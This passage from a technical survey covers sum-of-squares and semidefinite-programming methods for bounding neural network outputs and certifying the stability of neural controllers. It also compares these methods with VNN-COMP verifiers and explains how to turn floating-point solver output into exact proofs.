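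In the comparison, each of the other tools makes a single pass over the input set. Dividing each of the five input ranges into three parts would give 243 smaller boxes, on which α-CROWN's linear bounds are tighter. At 3.1 seconds per box, α-CROWN would process all of them in about 13 minutes, compared with the 43 minutes that the tightest SDP needs. The experiment does not include this case, so it is unknown whether the result would beat a width of 93.1.

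### Splitting the input set

The SDP also benefits from splitting. In the example of the two identical neurons, if we cut the input interval at 0, interval propagation shows that both neurons are active on the right half, where y₁ = y₂ = x, and inactive on the left half, where y₁ = y₂ = 0. The difference is therefore exactly 0 on both halves, a result that required products across neurons without the cut.

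Khalife and colleagues use splitting to verify complete properties of ACAS Xu. The network outputs five scores, y₁ to y₅. Property φ₁ requires y₁ to stay at or below 1500 on the given input set, which is a single claim of the form aᵀz ≤ b. Properties φ₃ and φ₄ require that y₁ is not the lowest score, so at least one of the other four must be less than or equal to y₁. Which one may vary with the input, so no single inequality between two scores expresses the property.

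One SDP can still prove it. We choose nonnegative weights λ₂, …, λ₅ that are not all zero, and certify that

λ₂(y₂ − y₁) + λ₃(y₃ − y₁) + λ₄(y₄ − y₁) + λ₅(y₅ − y₁) ≤ 0

on the input set. At every input, at least one difference with a positive weight must then be zero or negative, since otherwise the sum would be positive. The weights are unknowns of the SDP, so the solver chooses them along with the other multipliers. If only one weight is positive, we are back to comparing y₁ with a single fixed score.

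If the SDP is infeasible, the method divides the input set and tries each part separately, and may find different weights for each. The property holds if every part has a certificate. Khalife and colleagues verified φ₁, φ₃ and φ₄ this way for all the networks these properties apply to. They do not report how many parts this required or how long it took.

### Complete verifiers

Splitting can make a verifier complete. The verifier can split the input set, or it can split on the sign of an unstable ReLU neuron's pre-activation x, with x ≥ 0 in one branch and x ≤ 0 in the other. When no unstable neurons remain, the network is affine on each branch, and if linear inequalities describe the input set, a linear program decides a linear claim exactly. Because n unstable neurons can produce 2ⁿ branches, branch and bound computes bounds for each branch and stops splitting a branch once its bounds prove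 the claim.

Tighter bounds let a verifier close branches earlier, but they take longer to compute. In the time needed to solve one SDP, a verifier can often examine many branches with linear bounds, especially if a GPU processes many at once.

Verifiers that use the fast bounds have recently performed best in practice. In 2025 and 2026, α,β-CROWN won an annual competition that compares neural-network verifiers on hardware of equal cost. It propagates linear bounds on a GPU, includes the case distinctions in those bounds, and tightens the bounds with further inequalities called cutting planes. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming.

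In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second, and PyRAT was third again (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). None of the teams' descriptions of the thirteen 2026 tools mentions semidefinite programming.

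Beating other tools in a single pass is weak evidence of how the SDP would compare with them as complete verifiers. One competition participant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. Apart from the search, this is how Khalife and colleagues used α-CROWN. SuperSimple finished ninth in 2026. NNV and CORA, which finished fifth and sixth, also do more in the competition than in the single-pass comparison. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV switches from rough to exact set computations when the rough ones fail, and CORA splits both inputs and neurons.

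The 2026 ACAS Xu benchmark contains 186 instances, each consisting of a network and a property, and allows six hours for all of them, or an average of 116 seconds per instance. One bound from the SDP with blocks takes about twice that long, but the version without blocks takes only 8.3 seconds and could be used on several branches.

The approaches also reach very different network sizes:

| | Largest network | Parameters |
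|---|---|---|
| SDP, tanh benchmark | 384 neurons, 40 inputs | about 24,000 |
| SDP, ACAS Xu | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 13,000 |
| Competition, 2026 | VGG-16 image classifier, about 150,000 inputs | 138 million |

For VGG-16, the inputs alone would give ξ about 150,000 entries, and storing one dense matrix M of that size in double precision would take about 180 gigabytes. The last row needs caution because a network's presence in the competition does not mean that the tools can prove much about it. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. A verifier that runs out of time earns no points, and even complete verifiers are guaranteed to reach an answer only if they have unlimited time.

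Small networks matter more for control than image classifiers do, and the competition's tools are improving on them too. One benchmark requires proofs of stability for a controller with a 275-parameter network. The α,β-CROWN team, quoted by Kaulen and colleagues, says a technique it added in 2025 cut the total running time for such proofs by more than half.

The SDP may be most useful as a preprocessing step for these tools. When Khalife and colleagues gave α-CROWN the neuron ranges from polytope propagation, its output intervals for ACAS Xu became about 33% narrower. They propose computing the ranges once for the whole input set, before any branching, so that every branch can reuse them. They measured the effect on a single pass of α-CROWN, and whether a full branch-and-bound run would save more time than the SDPs take has yet to be tested.

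## Polynomial multipliers over a whole network or control loop

The network SDP multiplies every neuron bound by a constant. The multipliers can also be polynomials in all of the network's variables, so that the weight of one neuron's bound depends on what the other neurons do. To bound an output, Newton and Papachristodoulou describe the whole network as one region in its inputs, postactivations and outputs. They then look for the smallest b for which

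b − aᵀz − Σ σⱼgⱼ − Σ τₖhₖ

is SOS, where gⱼ ≥ 0 and hₖ = 0 are the constraints of all neurons and of the input set.

### What polynomial multipliers add

For two identical ReLU neurons with input x between −1 and 1, constant multipliers could prove only y₁ − y₂ ≤ ½. Products across neurons closed the gap to the true value 0. Multipliers of degree two also close it, without any change to the description. Write d = y₁ − y₂, h₁ = y₁(y₁ − x) and h₂ = y₂(y₂ − x). Then for every s > 0,

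```
s/2 − d²  =   (1/4s) · [ (d + s)²(2y₂ − x) + (d − s)²(2y₁ − x) ]
            + (s/2) · (1 + x − y₁ − y₂)
            − (d/2s) · (h₁ − h₂)
```

In the first line, 2y₂ − x is the sum of y₂ and y₂ − x, two inequalities of the description, and the squares are their multipliers. The bracket in the second line is the sum of the upper-edge bounds for the two neurons, which have certificates with constant multipliers. The third line contains only multiples of the equations. So d² ≤ s/2 has a certificate for every s > 0. With s = 2t², the identity

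t − d = (t − d)²/(2t) + (t² − d²)/(2t)

turns it into a certificate for y₁ − y₂ ≤ t, for any t > 0.

Constant multipliers failed because of averages in which a faulty point, where y₂ − x = −1 violates y₂ − x ≥ 0, cancelled a correct point, where y₂ − x = 1. The multiplier (d + s)² equals (1 + s)² at the faulty point, where the neurons disagree, and s² at the correct point, so the two weighted values no longer cancel.

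Such multipliers are hard to find. For the 305 variables of an ACAS Xu network, the Gram matrix of σ₀ has 306 rows if the multipliers are constants and 46,971 at half-degree two.

### Splitting a large Gram matrix

Most of these rows and columns link variables that no constraint mentions together. Sparse methods use this to replace the large matrix by several small ones:

1. Draw a graph with one vertex for each variable. Join two variables if some constraint contains both of them, or if the polynomial to be bounded multiplies them.
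2. Make the graph chordal. This means that every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. If a cycle has none, add one.
3. List the maximal cliques. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and it is maximal if no larger clique contains it.
4. Assign each constraint to a clique that contains all its variables, and build its multiplier from that clique's variables only.
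5. Write σ₀ as a sum of SOS polynomials, one for each clique, each with its own Gram matrix.

The last step uses a theorem that Agler, Helton, McCullough and Rodman proved in 1988. If the nonzero off-diagonal entries of a positive semidefinite matrix all lie on edges of a chordal graph, then the matrix is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each of which has nonzero entries only in the rows and columns of one maximal clique.

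The smallest interesting case has three variables t₁, t₂ and t₃, where t₁ and t₃ never meet. If p > 0, then

pt₁² + 2qt₁t₂ + rt₂² + 2kt₂t₃ + wt₃² = p(t₁ + (q/p)t₂)² + [(r − q²/p)t₂² + 2kt₂t₃ + wt₃²].

If the left-hand side is never negative, then the bracket is never negative either, because for any t₂ and t₃, choosing t₁ = −(q/p)t₂ makes the square zero. The quadratic therefore splits into one part for the clique {t₁, t₂} and one for {t₂, t₃}. In a chordal graph, we can always remove the variables one at a time in this way without creating new edges.

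Without a chord, the split can fail. On a cycle of four variables, the quadratic

√2(t₁² + t₂² + t₃² + t₄²) + 2t₁t₂ + 2t₂t₃ + 2t₃t₄ − 2t₄t₁

is never negative, since the eigenvalues of its matrix are 0 and 2√2. Each of the four edges would need a nonnegative part αtᵢ² ± 2tᵢtⱼ + βtⱼ², which requires αβ ≥ 1 and hence α + β ≥ 2. The four parts need square terms with coefficients that add up to at least 8, but only 4√2 ≈ 5.66 is available. Adding the chord between t₁ and t₃ creates two cliques of three variables, and then the theorem guarantees a split.

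With constant multipliers and quadratic constraints, the decomposition excludes no certificates, because σ₀ has only one Gram matrix, which has the sparsity of the graph. At higher degrees, a polynomial may be SOS only through squares that mix variables from different cliques, so a sparse search can miss a certificate that a dense search of the same degree would find.

### Why layers form a chain

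Newton and Papachristodoulou illustrate the method on a network with one input u between −1 and 1, three hidden layers of one ReLU neuron each, and one output z:

| Constraints | Variables they contain |
|---|---|
| Limits on the input | u |
| ReLU conditions of the first neuron | u, y₁ |
| ReLU conditions of the second neuron | y₁, y₂ |
| ReLU conditions of the third neuron | y₂, y₃ |
| Output as an affine function of y₃ | y₃, z |

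The graph is the path u – y₁ – y₂ – y₃ – z. It has no cycles, so it is chordal, and its maximal cliques are its four edges. With multipliers of degree two, σ₀ needs four 6×6 Gram matrices with 84 free entries in total, whereas the dense version needs one 21×21 matrix with 231. With 100 hidden layers, σ₀ needs 101 matrices of size 6×6, whereas the dense version needs one of size 5,356×5,356.

No clique contains both u and z, yet the certificate proves a bound on z that depends on the limits on u. The connection runs through the shared variables. Every certificate built from these four cliques has the form

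b − z = r₁(y₁) + [r₂(y₂) − r₁(y₁)] + [r₃(y₃) − r₂(y₂)] + [b − z − r₃(y₃)],

where each of the four terms has a certificate from the constraints of one clique. To see this, look at the part of the certificate that belongs to {u, y₁}. It equals b − z minus the other parts, none of which contains u, so it is a polynomial r₁ in y₁ alone. The same argument, repeated along the path, gives r₂ and r₃.

The inequality r₁(y₁) ≥ 0 is a proven bound on the first layer. It implies r₂(y₂) ≥ 0 on the second layer, and so on up to the output. Bound propagation also works layer by layer, but it fixes one layer's limits before computing the next layer's. The SDP instead optimizes r₁, r₂ and r₃ together to minimize b.

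In a wider network, each vertex of the path becomes a layer. A neuron's constraints involve its own postactivation and all postactivations of the previous layer, so the maximal cliques are pairs of neighbouring layers, and ℓ hidden layers give ℓ + 1 cliques, each with its own Gram matrix. If every layer has w neurons, a clique has 2w variables, and its Gram matrix at half-degree two has (w + 1)(2w + 1) rows, regardless of depth. That is 153 rows for eight neurons per layer, 1,326 for 25 and 8,385 for 64.

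Slope constraints between distant layers enlarge the cliques, but products of constraints on two neurons in the same layer do not, because those neurons already share a clique.

### The first network studies

In 2020, Chen, Lasserre, Magron and Pauwels used sparse polynomial optimization to bound the Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher also applied it to Lipschitz constants that year. Newton and Papachristodoulou cite both works as scalable.

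For a ReLU network, a Lipschitz bound becomes a polynomial problem if one adds a variable s for the slope of each neuron, with

s(s − 1) = 0,  x(s − ½) ≥ 0.

The equation makes s either 0 or 1, and the inequality makes it 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. The network's derivative is then a polynomial in the slopes, with degree equal to the number of hidden layers.

At x = 0 these conditions allow both slopes, which can loosen the bound. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its derivative is s₁ + s₂, and at x = 0 the description allows s₁ = s₂ = 1. The description is sound because it contains the relation, but it also contains this extra point, so no certificate of any degree can use it to prove a bound below 2.

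In 2022, Newton and Papachristodoulou applied the layer cliques to output bounds for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks with random Gaussian weights. They also used term sparsity, which drops links between monomials that the constraints do not call for. For each network they tried constant multipliers and, where possible, multipliers of degree two. The table gives solution times in seconds for networks with two inputs and two outputs:

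| Network (layers × width) | Degree-two multipliers | Constant multipliers | α,β-CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 5 × 8 | 688 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid, 5 × 25 | too expensive | 71.0 | 38.9 | 0.05 |
| tanh, 12 × 5 | 462 | 2.0 | 208 | 0.2 |

DeepPoly, which propagates linear bounds, was the fastest and least accurate method. On the ReLU network, constant multipliers gave the same output set as the SDP of Fazlyab and colleagues, as expected because the decomposition loses nothing. Degree-two multipliers gave a nearly optimal set but took about 200 times as long. On the sigmoid network, even constant multipliers gave tighter bounds than α,β-CROWN.

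Newton and Papachristodoulou also measured how the time grows with depth for networks with two neurons per layer. On ReLU networks, the sparse method with constant multipliers was much faster than three other SDP methods and scaled about as well as α,β-CROWN, which had numerical errors beyond 400 layers. On sigmoid and tanh networks, it scaled much better than α,β-CROWN. When they fixed the depth at 100 layers and increased the width, the dense version of their method exceeded the time limit with more than two neurons per layer.

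These tests favour the sparse method because the networks are deep and narrow, which suits layer cliques, and because everything ran on a four-core processor, although α,β-CROWN is built for GPUs. The random weights are also a concern. In Newton and Papachristodoulou's preprint, the outputs of a ten-layer sigmoid network with 50 neurons per layer converged to a point, so a tight bound on such a network is weak evidence that the method would work well on trained ones. They leave tests on real networks to later work.

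### Creating a chain by adding variables

A network has a chain of cliques only because the hidden variables stay in the description. Balada Gaggioli and colleagues turned this observation into a general method in April 2026. They consider polynomials that one can compute in steps, where each step combines the previous state sᵢ₋₁ with one new variable xᵢ. One example is

s₁ = x₁,  sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁² + xᵢ.

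After three steps the result is x₁⁴ + 2x₁²x₂ + x₂² + x₃, and after ten steps it has degree 512 and involves all ten variables. If the states remain as variables, every equation has degree two and involves only three variables.

The paper develops two hierarchies of SDPs for such problems and proves that the bounds from both converge to the true optimum. Let rᵢ be the number of state variables after step i. For a network, the states are the hidden-layer outputs and rᵢ is the width of a layer.

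The *state-lifting chordal* hierarchy uses the cliques of the enlarged problem. Each clique contains the variables of two neighbouring states and one new variable, at most rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + 1 in total. For feedforward networks, these cliques are essentially the layer cliques of 2022.

The *state-lifting push-forward* hierarchy needs only rᵢ + 1 variables at a time, because it replaces the next state with its formula instead of keeping it as a variable. In the chain of bounds above, r₂(s₂) − r₁(s₁) becomes r₂(F(s₁, x₂)) − r₁(s₁), where F is the formula for the next state. The substitution raises the degree, so if F is quadratic, a polynomial r₂ of degree four becomes one of degree eight.

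Smaller groups of variables do not always give smaller matrices. In the example with one state variable, the chordal version needs a 10×10 Gram matrix for three variables at half-degree two, while the push-forward version needs a 15×15 matrix for two variables at half-degree four. The substitution also requires F to be a polynomial. ReLU and tanh layers are not polynomial, so they need an approximation or additional constraints.

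Balada Gaggioli and colleagues test the hierarchies on Markov chains, quantum control and feedforward networks. They report certified bounds for problems with hundreds of variables, in some cases a thousand. This range covers all three applications, so it does not by itself show that the method handles networks of this size.

### Certificates during training

So far the certificate comes after training. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning*, make the search for a certificate part of the training itself. A network predicts the coefficients of a polynomial, and a final layer solves a sparse SDP and returns a certified lower bound on that polynomial. Training then adjusts the network to improve the certified value. One of their examples is

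1 + Σ (ξᵢ⁴ + aᵢξᵢ) + Σ bᵢξᵢξᵢ₊₁,

with coefficients aᵢ and bᵢ from the network. Its cliques are pairs of neighbouring variables, so n variables lead to n − 1 matrices of size 6×6.

Training needs the derivative of the certified value with respect to each coefficient, and the dual of the SDP provides it with almost no extra computation. The certified value is the minimum of L applied to the polynomial, taken over the linear maps L introduced earlier. If b₁ increases by a small amount δ, the value changes by δ·L(ξ₁ξ₂) for the optimal L, plus an effect from adjusting L that shrinks faster than δ. The derivative with respect to b₁ is therefore L(ξ₁ξ₂), which the solver has already computed.

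Gursoy and Mansard compared their layer with CVXPYLayers, a general tool for differentiating through convex optimization problems. On the same sparse relaxation of a binary optimization problem, their layer was 1.6 times as fast for 16 variables and 2.65 times as fast for 128. They also report using 1.7 GiB of memory instead of 160 GiB on relatively large problems, but that comparison is with a dense formulation, so sparsity itself probably explains most of the saving. In a design task, the trained model had no certified violations on new instances, including those of new sizes.

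The certificate in this work concerns the polynomial that the network predicts, not the network's input-output map. The layer also assumes that the learned numbers appear only in the SDP's objective. In network verification, the trained weights appear in the constraints, so the layer in this form cannot train a network to have tighter output bounds.

### Control loops

When a network controls a physical system, the usual requirement is stability. The state x should stay near a target, here the origin, if it starts close enough, and should approach the target over time. Detailleur and colleagues cite a result that deciding stability is NP-hard even when the network has a single neuron.

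They consider a system with polynomial dynamics x⁺ = f(x, u), where x⁺ is the next state and the network computes the control input u from x. The region for one time step contains three groups of constraints:

- the controller's constraints for the current state, hidden values and control input, which form the vector ζ = (x, λ, u)
- the same constraints for their successors ζ⁺
- the equation x⁺ = f(x, u)

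This list does not require solving for the outputs, so it also covers networks whose neurons depend on one another in a loop, as long as every input determines a unique output.

The proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function V, which acts like an energy that the system loses at every step. V may depend on the hidden values as well as the state, which is why the model needs a second copy of the controller. For a ReLU network, V can thus be piecewise polynomial in x although it is a polynomial in ζ. The SDP looks for a V with two certificates, one for V ≥ 0 and one for

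V(ζ) − V(ζ⁺) − |x|² ≥ 0,

where the constraints of both copies have SOS multipliers and the equations have arbitrary ones. V and the multipliers enter linearly, so one SDP finds them all.

If both inequalities hold for every state, adding up the second one along a trajectory gives

|x₀|² + |x₁|² + … + |x_N|² ≤ V(ζ₀) − V(ζ_{N+1}) ≤ V(ζ₀).

The sum stays bounded for all N, so xₖ tends to zero. If V is continuous in x, the inequalities also imply that its only minimum is at the origin. V must have a minimum because V(ζ) ≥ |x|² makes it grow far from the origin, and the minimum cannot be at any other state because the next step from there would lower V. Trajectories that start near the origin therefore stay near it.

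Closing the loop also changes the sparsity. The controller alone forms a chain from x through the hidden layers to u, but the plant's equation contains both x and u, so it joins the two ends. With two hidden layers, this creates a chordless cycle of length four. Adding x to every clique makes the graph chordal again, and it adds few variables if the state has a low dimension.

### A certificate for an unstable system

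Most real controllers work only near the target, so one would like to require the decrease only for states in some set. Detailleur and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that this can go wrong. The system x⁺ = 2x doubles its distance from the origin at every step and is obviously unstable. Require the decrease only where x² ≤ ¼, and take

V(x) = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5 = (x² − 4)²/5.

V is a square and so never negative. Expanding gives V(x) − V(2x) = 4.8x² − 3x⁴, and therefore

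V(x) − V(2x) − x² = 3.05x² + 3x²(¼ − x²).

This is a valid certificate, with σ₀ = 3.05x² and multiplier 3x². (Detailleur and colleagues use the multiplier x⁴, which gives a longer sum of squares.) The SDP is feasible, its solution is exact, and the system is unstable.

The reason is that V has a local maximum at the origin, where it equals 3.2. It falls to zero at x = ±2, so it decreases as the state moves away:

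| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| V(x) | 3.18 | 3.14 | 2.95 | 2.26 | 0.41 | 7.79 |

The certificate covers the steps that start at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. After that, the state is outside the set, and the certificate does not restrict how V changes. The argument that sums |xₖ|² also fails there, because it needs the decrease in V at every step of the trajectory. The certificate proves only the encoded inequality, which does not imply stability unless trajectories stay in the set.

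### Encoding the missing condition

After finding V, earlier methods search in a second step for a level γ such that all states with V ≤ γ lie in the chosen set, and check that V is below γ at the origin. Because V decreases in the chosen set, no trajectory can leave such a level set. In the example, this step correctly fails. Since V(2) = 0, every nonempty level set contains x = 2, which lies outside the chosen set. But the first SDP does not require V to have large level sets inside the chosen set, so the second step can fail or give a small region even for a stable system.

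Detailleur and colleagues offer two alternatives. One is to allow only functions V that are zero at the origin and positive elsewhere in the set. The unstable system then has no certificate, because going backwards from x to x/2, x/4 and so on, V would have to increase at every step and yet, by continuity, approach V(0) = 0. A solution of this restricted SDP proves local stability by itself, but finding the size of the region still requires the level γ.

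Geyer, Tuttas and colleagues (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification on Manifolds with Applications in Spacecraft Attitude Control*, encode positivity similarly, by requiring V(x) − ε|x|² to be SOS. They study systems without neural networks, but they also have to choose a property that can hold. On the curved spaces that describe a satellite's orientation, no equilibrium can attract every starting point, so they certify convergence from almost all of them.

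The other alternative is to search for the set too. Detailleur and colleagues write it as σ(ζ) ≤ α, where σ is an SOS polynomial that is zero at the origin, and require another certificate that the next state lies in the set whenever the current one does. A solution proves that every trajectory starting in the set converges to the origin. For x⁺ = 2x, no bounded set around the origin satisfies the next-state condition.

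Since σ is now unknown and also has unknown multipliers, the problem is no longer convex. The method starts with a small ellipsoid from the linearized system and then alternates between two steps:

1. Fix σ, and find the largest α for which all certificates exist.
2. Fix the multipliers of α − σ, and look for a better σ and a larger α, with a further certificate that the new set contains the old one.

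Each α requires one SDP, so both steps use a line search. The set never shrinks, and every round produces a complete proof of stability.

### Two numerical examples

The first example is a two-state mass-spring system with nonlinear damping. The controller uses two neurons with the softplus substitute and the damping uses the tanh substitute, so the model of the loop is exact. Solving one SDP gave a degree-four Lyapunov function, which shows that the system converges from every starting state.

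In the second example, the speed-like state x₂ grows by 5% at each step, and the control can change it by at most 0.1 per step. No controller can bring the system back once |x₂| reaches 2, so only local stability is possible. Detailleur and colleagues used 62,500 samples to train a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons to imitate a model predictive controller, which solves an optimization problem at every step. They added two neurons to limit the output.

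The alternating method enlarged the certified set over seven rounds. The final set is smaller than the set of states where the original controller's optimization problem has a solution, but it includes some states outside that set. The network therefore provably stabilizes the system from some states where the controller it imitates is undefined.

Even this loop has 30 variables, counting both copies of the controller, and a full Gram matrix for polynomials of degree six would have 5,456 rows. Detailleur and colleagues therefore used only some of the monomials, and they leave finding a better selection to future work.

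Both results also depend on a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The Gram matrix published for the first example has a zero on its diagonal but entries of up to 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the same row, so as printed it is not positive semidefinite. In the second example, the method stopped because the solver reported a problem as infeasible, although the previous step had already produced a solution to it.

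## From a solver's output to a proof

Most SDP solvers use interior-point methods, which start from positive semidefinite matrices that violate the linear equations, then reduce the violation step by step. *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2017) explains that the solver stops once the violation is small, typically about 10⁻⁸. So when it reports "feasible", the identity q = σ₀ + Σ σⱼgⱼ holds only approximately. Rounding may also leave a Gram matrix with slightly negative eigenvalues.

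A false bound can pass such a test. The bound (x + 1)/2 − y ≥ 10⁻⁹ is false at both ends of the ReLU graph on the interval from −1 to 1, where the left-hand side is 0. But the earlier certificate for the upper edge satisfies the required identity with an error of 10⁻⁹ in the constant term, which is within the solver's tolerance.

Here the bound is wrong by only 10⁻⁹, but the damage can be much larger. Roux (2022), in a talk with the same title, gives the example of a program that repeatedly sets x₁ to x₁x₂ and then x₂ to −x₁, starting anywhere with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.5². A solver proposed that the polynomial

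p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5 × 10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)

stays nonnegative forever. Three passes through the loop are enough to refute this:

| Passes | x₁ | x₂ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 3.42 |
| 1 | 1.12 | −1.12 | 3.29 |
| 2 | −1.26 | 1.26 | 2.59 |
| 3 | −1.59 | 1.59 | −2.38 |

Roux also shows that Adjé, Garoche and Magron published an incorrect degree-six invariant in 2015. Martin-Dorel and Roux tested their method on 18 loop-invariant problems, three of which are false. In *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants* (2017), Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan call solver results in program verification "often unreliable".

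A small violation does not show that an exact solution exists nearby. *Sieve-SDP* (2017) points out that on some SDPs, solvers may return a "fake" solution with an arbitrarily small violation. In the earlier example, x ≥ 0 has no certificate on the single point described by −x² ≥ 0, but the certificate for x + 10⁻⁸ ≥ 0 satisfies the identity for x up to an error of 10⁻⁸. The only visible sign of trouble is that certificate's multiplier of 25 million.

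### Absorbing the residual

The standard repair keeps the solver's multipliers and corrects σ₀. Let Q be the solver's Gram matrix for σ₀, with s rows, and compute the residual

r = q − Σ σⱼgⱼ − Σ τₖhₖ − vᵀQv,

which would be zero in an exact certificate. Suppose that no coefficient of r exceeds η in absolute value.

1. For each monomial in r, find all entries of the Gram matrix that contribute to it, and divide its coefficient equally among them. This gives a symmetric matrix E with r = vᵀEv, and no entry of E exceeds η in absolute value.
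2. Replace Q by Q + E. The identity q = vᵀ(Q + E)v + Σ σⱼgⱼ + Σ τₖhₖ is now exact.
3. For any vector w, we have wᵀEw ≥ −η(|w₁| + … + |wₛ|)² ≥ −sη|w|², where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
4. If the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least sη, then wᵀQw ≥ sη|w|², so wᵀ(Q + E)w ≥ 0 and Q + E is positive semidefinite.

For the tanh band with the full list of monomials, s = 36, so with η = 10⁻⁸ the smallest eigenvalue must be at least 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. With only the nine necessary monomials, 9 × 10⁻⁸ is enough.

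The condition is stricter than necessary because it allows for the worst possible E. For s = 36 there are 120 monomials, and the squares of E's entries add up to at most 120η². No eigenvalue of E exceeds the square root of this sum in absolute value, so a smallest eigenvalue of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ would also be enough.

To leave room for the repair, one can add the constraint that Q − cI be positive semidefinite when running the solver, where I is the identity matrix and c is somewhat larger than sη. Roux calls this padding.

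The available room also depends on the choice of coordinate. At every point of the region, q is at least vᵀQv, so the smallest eigenvalue of Q cannot exceed q/|v|² there. In the example bound for tanh on the interval from −6 to −4, q is about 0.07 at x = −6, but v contains x⁷, so |v|² is more than 7.8 × 10¹⁰. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore below 10⁻¹², and the repair fails if η is 10⁻⁸. If we use u = x + 5 instead, which runs from −1 to 1, |v|² is at most about 36 and this obstacle disappears.

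### What has to be checked rigorously

The solver also reports an error estimate, but it computes this estimate in floating-point arithmetic, so it cannot be part of a proof. A separate program must establish four facts:

- No coefficient of r exceeds η. Interval arithmetic can prove this. So can exact fractions, since every floating-point number is a fraction.
- Every monomial in r is a product of two entries of v. Otherwise E does not exist.
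- The smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least sη.
- The Gram matrix of every multiplier σⱼ is positive semidefinite. These matrices need no extra room, because the repair does not change them.

If a multiplier's matrix has an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁹, we can add 10⁻⁹ to each diagonal entry and recompute r. We don't need to check the eigenvalues for multipliers of equations.

Cholesky decomposition can check the eigenvalues. This algorithm tries to write a matrix as RᵀR and fails if it has to take the square root of a negative number. In floating-point arithmetic, it may succeed on a matrix with a slightly negative eigenvalue. Siegfried Rump proved in 2006 that subtracting a small number from the diagonal beforehand rules this out. For a 36 × 36 matrix in double precision, that number is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ times the sum of the diagonal entries. Unless those entries are very large, the subtracted number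 is negligible next to sη.

The solver's output for the network SDP is easier to repair because this SDP has no equality constraints. The multipliers determine the matrix M directly, so it is enough to make sure that no multiplier is negative and to bound the largest eigenvalue of M. If this eigenvalue is at most δ, then b − aᵀz ≥ −δ|ξ|². In the largest random tanh networks, ξ has 425 entries between −1 and 1, so raising b by 425δ gives a proven bound. For δ = 10⁻⁷, the increase is about 0.00004.

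This correction does not work in a proof of global stability, because the state can be arbitrarily large. The published Gram matrix for the mass-spring system, which has a zero on its diagonal, therefore needs a different repair, such as removing the monomial for that entry and solving again.

### Why tight bounds resist the repair

If q is zero at some point of the region, every term of the certificate is zero there, including σ₀ = vᵀQv. Since Q is positive semidefinite, Qv = 0 at that point, so Q has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Every certificate of the bound has this zero eigenvalue, so no solver setting can produce the required sη.

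The upper edge of ReLU touches the graph at (−1, 0) and (1, 1). With v = (x, y, 1), the edge's Gram matrix maps both (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) to zero, so two of its three eigenvalues are zero. A solver typically returns tiny numbers in place of these zeros, some possibly negative.

Loosening the bound slightly solves the problem. For any t > 0,

3t = t(x² + y² + 1) + t(x − y)² + 2t(1 − x²) + 2ty(x − y).

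If we add this identity to the exact certificate, q increases by 3t, and Q gains t times the identity matrix and another square. The smallest eigenvalue of Q is then at least t. With s = 3 and η = 10⁻⁸, we need t = 3 × 10⁻⁸, which gives the bound y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + 9 × 10⁻⁸.

Q can also be singular when the bound has a margin. In the earlier ReLU program with x + 1 ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0, nothing could cancel an x² term in σ₀, so a row of Q had to be zero. *Sieve-SDP* automates this kind of reasoning by deleting such rows and columns before any solver runs, and it often detects infeasibility in the process. *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* (2009) argues that searching for proofs that a system of polynomial inequalities has no solution leads to degenerate SDPs in general.

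### Rounding to an exact certificate

Instead of proving that an exact certificate exists, one can write it down. In 2008, Helfried Peyrl and Pablo Parrilo proposed a method with three steps:

1. Round the entries of the solver's Gram matrix to fractions.
2. Project the result onto the matrices that satisfy the linear equations exactly, which means choosing the nearest such matrix.
3. Check in exact arithmetic that the projected matrix is positive semidefinite.

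The projection adds the same matrix E as the repair above, now computed for the rounded Q. For the quartic F = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ from the first section, suppose a solver returns q₁₂ ≈ −1.873 and q₃₃ ≈ 2.746, and we round to −1.9 and 2.7. The equation q₃₃ + 2q₁₂ = −1 then fails by 0.1. Because q₁₂ appears twice in the matrix, three entries contribute to the equation, and the projection adds 1/30 to each. The resulting values, q₁₂ = −28/15 and q₃₃ = 41/15, satisfy the equation exactly. Since −28/15 lies between −3 and −0.77, the matrix is positive semidefinite.

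*Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) gives a condition under which the method must succeed. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix, and let δ be its distance from the set of matrices that satisfy the equations, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. The condition is that δ < λ and rounding moves the matrix by less than √(λ² − δ²). The correction that takes the solver's matrix to the set has length δ and is perpendicular to the set, while the part of the rounding error that survives the projection lies along it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the two together move the matrix by less than λ, so no eigenvalue can become negative.

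With λ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, the limit is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. Rounding the entries of a 36 × 36 matrix to eight decimal places changes the matrix by at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, so eight places are enough.

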